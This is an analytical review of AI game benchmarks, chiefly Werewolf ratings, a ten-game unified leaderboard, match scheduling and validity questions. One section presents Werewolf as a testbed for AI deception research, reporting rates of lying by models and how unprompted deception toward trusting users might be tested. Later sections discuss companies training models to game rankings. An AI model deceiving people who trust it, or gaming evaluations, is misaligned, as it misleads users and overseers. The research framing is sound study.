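Werewolf has eight players: two Werewolves, who know each other, and a village team of one Seer, one Doctor and four Villagers. At night the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose a victim. In the morning the moderator announces any death and reveals the victim's role. The survivors speak in turn for up to two rounds, then vote to exile one player, whose role also becomes public. The village wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

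Under the standard rules the village had a simple winning plan. The Seer announced their role at once, and the Doctor protected the Seer every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for fairer rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats, in 500 games for each set of rules:

| Rules | Village win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| Doctor can't protect themselves | 72.4% |
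| Also: tied votes remove nobody, and the speaking and voting order is fixed | 60.6% |
| Also: the order rotates, and the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

They present the changes as a way to break the Seer-and-Doctor plan. But the biggest drop came when they changed the rules for ties and the speaking order, before they banned repeated protection. The final drop of about four points could be due to chance. All these games used a single model, and the balance may be different for other models.

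### How the Werewolf ratings work

A simple win rate mixes skill with luck in the draw of roles, since a model that often drew the weaker side would win less. It also counts common roles most, even if they do little to separate the models. The platform instead uses game-theoretic evaluation, which starts from each model's win rate in each role. Suppose two models had these results:

| | As Werewolf | As Seer |
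|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 58% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |

The method treats the comparison as a game among three imaginary players. Two each pick a model and want theirs to have the higher win rate. The third picks the role and wants the largest possible gap between the two models. If the models are A and B, the third player gets 20 points for choosing Werewolf and 2 for choosing Seer.

The method then computes a correlated equilibrium, which is a set of probabilities for combinations of two models and a role, under which none of the three players would gain by departing from the choice drawn for them. Many equilibria can exist, and the method uses the one with the most evenly spread probabilities so that the result doesn't depend on a single role. In the example, every draw that matches A against B uses the Werewolf role, and the other draws match a model against itself.

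A model's rating is its average advantage in win rate over the opponents and roles in these draws. Here A gets 0 and B about −5.5, so B's small edge as Seer barely helps it. If win rates were known exactly, no model could rate above zero, because one that did would be a better choice than the ones drawn. A model can therefore have a negative rating without being below average. The platform's version shrinks differences that remain uncertain after the available games, which probably explains how the top model could end up slightly above zero.

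### Results and what the roles reveal

The Werewolf ranking covers eight models and 31,472 games. The last column gives ordinary Elo ratings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues computed these by counting a win for one model over another whenever its team beat the other's.

| Model | Game-theoretic rating, % (95% interval) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 |
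| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, and Elo separates the top two at least as clearly. The more complicated method's main advantage is that it breaks a rating down by role. The large number of games matters more for the order than the choice of method. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), while the full set contained none.

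The two Gemini models did well on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse as Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues interpret this as difficulty sharing private information without attracting suspicion, but a low score as Seer could also come from investigating the wrong players, and win rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. GPT-5 mini was weak in every role. In a separate analysis of teamwork, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's average win rate in every role.

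Skill at a game with hidden cards evidently doesn't guarantee skill at one with hidden roles. Grok 4 won money at poker but came seventh of eight at Werewolf, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money at poker and came first at Werewolf.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried simpler measures, which barely separated the models. Precision in identifying roles was around 0.65 for all of them, and a score for successful voting was close to 1.0. Players tended to settle on one target during the discussion, and a model that voted differently risked revealing what it knew, so votes mostly showed agreement with the group. Survival was also a poor measure, because a Seer can help the team by dying at the right moment.

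Asking models directly what they believe would avoid this problem. Joshi describes MafiaScope, a test based on a similar game, which questions a copy of each player after every public statement and compares the answers with the true roles. However, the answers changed 34.8 percent of the time when models were asked again about the same situation.

### Werewolf as a test of deception

Kelly calls Werewolf "a secure environment for agentic safety research," and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make the same argument. Models have to lie as Werewolves and detect lies as villagers, but their lies harm nobody outside the game. Researchers can also look for statements that contradict what a model knew, because the true roles are on record and each model writes its private reasoning separately from its public message.

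The published ratings make little use of this because they are based on wins, not on how often models lie. A model can win as a Werewolf by choosing its victims well, or because the villagers argue among themselves. WOLF, another Werewolf test that Joshi summarizes, does measure lying. Its werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 percent of their turns, and the other players' judgments of who was deceptive were only about 52 percent accurate. But WOLF relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest.

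Even a perfect count would mainly measure how well a model deceives when told to play a liar and help its team win. Lying is then a legitimate move, as bluffing is in poker, so a model that does it well isn't necessarily dishonest with users. A low score could mean that a model can't lie convincingly or that it won't try. Detecting lies is also easier to practice in Werewolf than elsewhere, because every villager knows from the start that exactly two of the other seven players are Werewolves.

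Lying by the village team would be the closest thing to unprompted deception in the game. A Villager can falsely claim to be the Seer to draw an attack, although the role doesn't require it. Researchers could use the public records to count how often each model does this. But everyone in the game expects lies. Testing whether a model deceives people who trust it requires a task in which the user expects honesty and the model has a reason to mislead but no instruction to do so.

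## One ranking across ten games, and what it measures

Game Arena combines its results into a single ranking called the Unified Leaderboard. Plomecka and colleagues describe the November 2026 edition, which covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models played 147,015 matches across the ten games.

### Choosing which matches to play

In most of the games, two models can play each other up to 40 times, 20 in each seating order. The limit is 80 for four in a row and bargaining, and 200 for poker, where a match is 100 hands. Playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have taken 384,200 matches.

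A scheduler reduces this number by giving fewer matches to pairs whose order is already clear. About every four minutes, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results of each game and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

q = Φ(|d| / s)

Here d is the estimated difference in strength, s is the standard error of that estimate, and Φ turns the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. A q of 0.5 means the two models are equally likely to be the stronger one, and a q near 1 means the order is almost certain.

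Up to a confidence of 0.95, the scheduler keeps the full target of T matches in each seating order. Above 0.95, it lowers the target to

T · (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05.

In poker, T is 100. At a confidence of 0.98, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so the target falls to 78 matches. At 0.99 it falls to 48. A pair that has already played 60 matches would play 18 more at 0.98 and none at 0.99. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

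The scheduler cut the number of matches by 61.7 percent. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played almost all of their allotted matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 15 percent of theirs. The matches cost $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million, and poker accounted for 72.5 percent of the spending. A poker match costs about $35 because each model makes about 258 decisions, while a bargaining game costs about 56 cents.

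The reported savings are slightly too high because the scheduler counted each match in the two team games as four separate results. This made its estimates seem more certain than they were, so it stopped some pairs too early. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that a corrected scheduler would have saved about 59 percent.

To check whether the shortcut distorts the ranking, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on the complete 18-model chess round-robin. It used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 98.9 percent of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs matched the full tournament's order for 97.9 percent of them. The scheduler also produced the same top five every time, while even spreading did so only about half the time. However, the scheduler's ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament than the ratings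 from even spreading. The researchers have made this check only for chess.

### The combined ranking

Without an adjustment, poker would count more than three times as much as chess, simply because it has more matches. Plomecka and colleagues therefore weight each result by one over the number of matches in its game, so that every game has the same total weight. They then fit one Bradley–Terry strength per model to all ten games at once. These are the top five:

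| Model | Rating (95% interval) | Games covered | Adjusted cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 (416–432) | 9 | 27.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 (354–368) | 9 | 7.2¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 (349–364) | 9 | 13.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 (306–321) | 10 | 14.2¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 (277–290) | 10 | 24.8¢ |

The cost figures are adjusted for differences between games, since a turn is much more expensive in some than in others. Gemini 4 Argon costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and is expected to score 41 percent against it. Lower in the ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol is five points behind GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost.

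The next table shows the results in the eight games other than chess and poker. The last model in each game has a rating of 0, so the first model's rating is also the gap between first and last.

| Game | Matches | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 9,470 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1375) | GPT-6 Astra (1328) | Grok 4.3 |
| Four in a row | 15,256 | Gemini 4 Carbon (995) | Gemini 4 Argon (908) | GPT-5 mini |
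| Dots and boxes | 12,020 | Claude Fable 5.2 (907) | GPT-6 Astra (716) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Lines of Action | 9,928 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1274) | Claude Fable 5.2 (1117) | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Dark Hex | 12,314 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (544) | Gemini 4 Carbon (515) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Bargaining | 28,326 | Gemini 4 Carbon (317) | GPT-5.5 (274) | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Word association | 9,612 | Gemini 4 Carbon (706) | Gemini 4 Argon (597) | Claude Sonnet 5 |
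| Coin game | 11,319 | GPT-5.5 (514) | Gemini 4 Carbon (506) | GPT-5.6 Luna |

The top two models' intervals overlap in checkers, Dark Hex and the coin game. The leader is clearly ahead in the other five games.

Bargaining fits this kind of ranking badly. Two players divide books, hats and basketballs, each knowing only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A good deal can leave both better off, but the ranking records only a win, a draw or a loss. If a win means getting more than the opponent, a model that accepts the smaller share of a good deal loses, while one that refuses every deal draws. The ranking would then reward refusing deals that a real negotiator's employer might want.

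### What the single number hides

The top three models have no poker results, which probably helps their combined ratings. The best poker player, GPT-6 Astra, is only about 110 points above the middle of the field in that game. Gemini 4 Carbon is about 230 points above the middle of the combined ranking, so it would need an unusually large lead in poker to keep its rating.

Gemini 4 Carbon's last place among 39 models in dots and boxes is stranger, given that it came first in chess, checkers, four in a row and Lines of Action. In dots and boxes, players take turns drawing lines between dots, and completing a box earns a point and another turn. Plomecka and colleagues don't explain the result. Gemini 4 Carbon used 46,326 tokens per turn, more than twice as many as any other model in that game, so it may have hit a length or time limit and forfeited. But high token use doesn't always lead to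 a last-place finish, since Grok 4.7 used even more in four in a row and came 15th. The match records should show whether Gemini 4 Carbon was outplayed or forfeited.

Two models can also have similar ratings but be strong at different games. In the earlier 23-model edition, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243. Claude Opus 5 won 54 of the 68 games they played against each other in checkers, four in a row, dots and boxes and Lines of Action, and drew one. GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight chess games and most of the poker matches, and led 8–2 in bargaining with 12 draws. In the 39-model edition, their ratings are 248 and 222, although neither entry changed. Someone choosing between them for a particular task would learn more from their results in individual games than from their overall ratings.

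Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had already found that a model's strength in one game doesn't carry over reliably to another. They planned a combined rating but warned against "collapsing performance into a single opaque score." Part of the difficulty is that if a model is much stronger in some games than in others, its combined rating depends on which matches it plays.

Plomecka and colleagues found this effect when they simulated removing each model and adding it again. The top three models' ratings fell by 61 to 71 points. The drop was systematic because the simulated scheduler usually stopped very uneven matchups after two games, while the real one had played about seven. A larger share of the returning model's games were therefore close matchups, which pulled its rating toward the middle. Gemini 4 Carbon's published interval is only about 15 points wide and doesn't account for this kind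 of uncertainty.

The order at the top is more reliable than the ratings. The same four models rank in the top four if any one of the ten games is left out, and under five of six alternative ways of combining the games. Under the other, GPT-5.5 passes GPT-6 Astra for fourth place. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. Only 11 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models are clearly separated.

### Skill profiles

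Plomecka and colleagues also publish a profile of each model, which gives more detail than a single number. They asked 15 AI researchers who were not co-authors to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Chess, for example, got 4.9 for planning and 0.1 for language.

For each game, the calculation multiplies a model's average advantage over the other models by each of the game's six ratings. It then averages the results over all the games the model played and rescales the scores for each skill so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Winning at chess therefore raises a model's planning score a lot but barely raises its language score.

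The researchers rated the games, not the models' play. A high planning score means a model did well in games that people think require planning, but it may have won them in another way. Claude Opus 5 has a higher planning score than GPT-5.6 Sol but lost all eight of their games of chess, which has the highest planning rating of the ten games.

The six scores are also less independent than they seem. All five open board games got at least 3.4 for planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, so a model that does well in them scores highly on all three. Only word association got more than 1.2 for language. Claude Opus 5 isn't in the current word-association ranking, so its language score comes from games that barely use language.

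Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top in all six skills. Its profile doesn't show that it came last in dots and boxes, and it scores highly for reasoning under uncertainty even though it hasn't played poker, the game that requires that skill most. The ratings are less reliable for the less familiar games, because only three researchers rated Lines of Action and the coin game, and the four who rated Dark Hex often disagreed.

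### Does game skill predict other abilities?

The platform's critics doubted from the start that winning games shows much about a model's ability to do useful work. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE, in *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025), that the chess exhibition "really only holds entertainment value" and would hardly sway executives who want to automate business work. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that the abilities games require apply directly to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response, but they don't test this.

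The disagreement is about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to see whether the results agree with other tests of similar abilities. Several studies have done this with their own sets of games:

- *AI GameStore* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.94 between its game results and a general index of AI ability, where 1 would mean identical order. It covered only seven models, so the true figure could be much lower.
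- In *The Token Games* (2026), where models set puzzles for each other, the ratings had correlations of 0.69 to 0.84 with tests written by experts.
- *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) compared results in eight game environments with nine existing tests, and the highest correlation was 0.66.
- *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that the connection depends on the game. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban tracked math and coding tests, while a courtroom game tracked a language test. With eight models and 20 tests, some of these matches could be coincidences.

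These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so a spelling test might rank them in much the same order. Strong general ability also doesn't guarantee strong play. The models tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025) came from a generation that excelled at math and programming, but none had a chess rating above 758, about the level of an average online player.

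*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that games measure something distinct from general AI ability. It used a program to generate card games with betting, each with its own deck, rounds and scoring, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches across 50 of them. Rankings based on twelve randomly chosen games typically correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from all 50. The 50-game ranking also predicted results in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, better than a general ranking of AI ability did.

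So strategic skill seems to carry over between games, at least when they have similar text formats. That answers part of Mueller's objection, but all these studies compare tests with other tests. To show that Game Arena's ranking is useful to a business, someone would have to compare it with how well the same models do the business's work.

### Training models on games

Mueller also wondered whether AI companies would start training their models for these competitions. They easily could, because the rules and the software are public. How much this would distort the ranking depends on whether game practice improves a model in general or only at the games.

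Some results suggest that training on games can make a model better at other tasks. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks by rewarding it for good results. The model then solved 63.5 percent of a separate set of reasoning problems, more than versions of it trained on math or on code. The paper also describes earlier work in which training on Sokoban or Tetris made a model better at planning problems and at tasks in a simulated online shop.

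Other studies suggest that the benefits are narrower. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that practice at rotating 3D objects helped a model with questions about angles and lengths, while the game Snake helped with other parts of visual math. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) found that skills carried over best among games about space and exploration. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes an experiment with 120 training setups in which training on more varied game worlds helped with related worlds but did little for very different ones.

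*STRATAGEM* (2026) points out that rewarding only wins can't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. Its training method favors general reasoning and produced large gains in competition math. A company trying to climb Game Arena's ranking wouldn't need to make that distinction.

The ranking shows signs of skill specific to one game. Three of Google's smaller Flash models came second, fourth and sixth in chess but 17th, 22nd and 25th in Lines of Action, where players try to join all their pieces into one group. Claude Opus 5 came 26th in chess and sixth in Lines of Action. The researchers gave the two games similar ratings for planning and tactics, so general ability at board games can't explain the difference. Google's models probably had more or better chess material in training, though this doesn't show that Google was trying to do well in the ranking.

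Four in a row and checkers are especially exposed to this kind of training, because programs that play them perfectly can supply unlimited correct moves. But a solved game also lets researchers measure models against perfect play instead of only against each other. Shadarevian and colleagues did this for 27 solved games and found that the leading models already matched perfect play, while weaker ones lost to it. Game Arena could run the same test with four in a row to find out when the game has stopped being useful.

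Adding new games makes targeted training less rewarding, but companies can start training models on each game as soon as it is public. Inventing games for each round of testing, as Shadarevian and colleagues do, is a better defense. A model can still benefit from general practice at games, but it can't memorize the solution to a game that didn't exist when it was trained.

### The effect of the prompt and harness

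The way a game is presented can greatly change the results. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in Craftax, a survival game, presenting the same world in three ways. The model earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7 percent with images and 0.3 percent with the game's original text. Extra memory and guidance helped some models but not others, so a harness can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

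Gemini 3.1 Pro came 27th of 28 in Game Arena's poker ranking but was in the leading group in the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues. Both tests involve hidden cards and betting, but their setups differ. Game Arena has models play 100-hand matches, gives them strategic advice in the prompt and counts matches won. Shadarevian and colleagues use single deals, list the legal actions and count chips. Either the games or the setup could explain the difference in results, and a poker ranking alone can't show which.

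Game Arena defends its comparison by saying that all models face the same rules and outsiders can inspect the code. This makes the comparison consistent, but one harness can still suit some models better than others. The old harness apparently held Anthropic's models back the most. After the update, the five re-run Claude models gained 54 to 101 points, while the two Gemini models gained 40 and 57 and Grok 4.3 gained 21.

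### Google's models in Google's ranking

That difference matters because Google runs the platform and its models hold the top two places. There is no sign that Google rigged the results, and some are embarrassing for the company. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money at poker in February, Gemini 3.5 Flash is last in the November poker ranking, and Google's best model is last in dots and boxes. The harness update also helped Anthropic's older models more than Google's.

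A biased choice of games would be harder to detect, since the public data cover only the games Google chose. Five of the ten games are open board games, and Gemini 4 Carbon won four of them. The same three models stay on top if each category of game gets equal weight instead of each game, so the number of board games doesn't explain Google's lead. A more independent test would have people outside Google choose the games and write the prompts.
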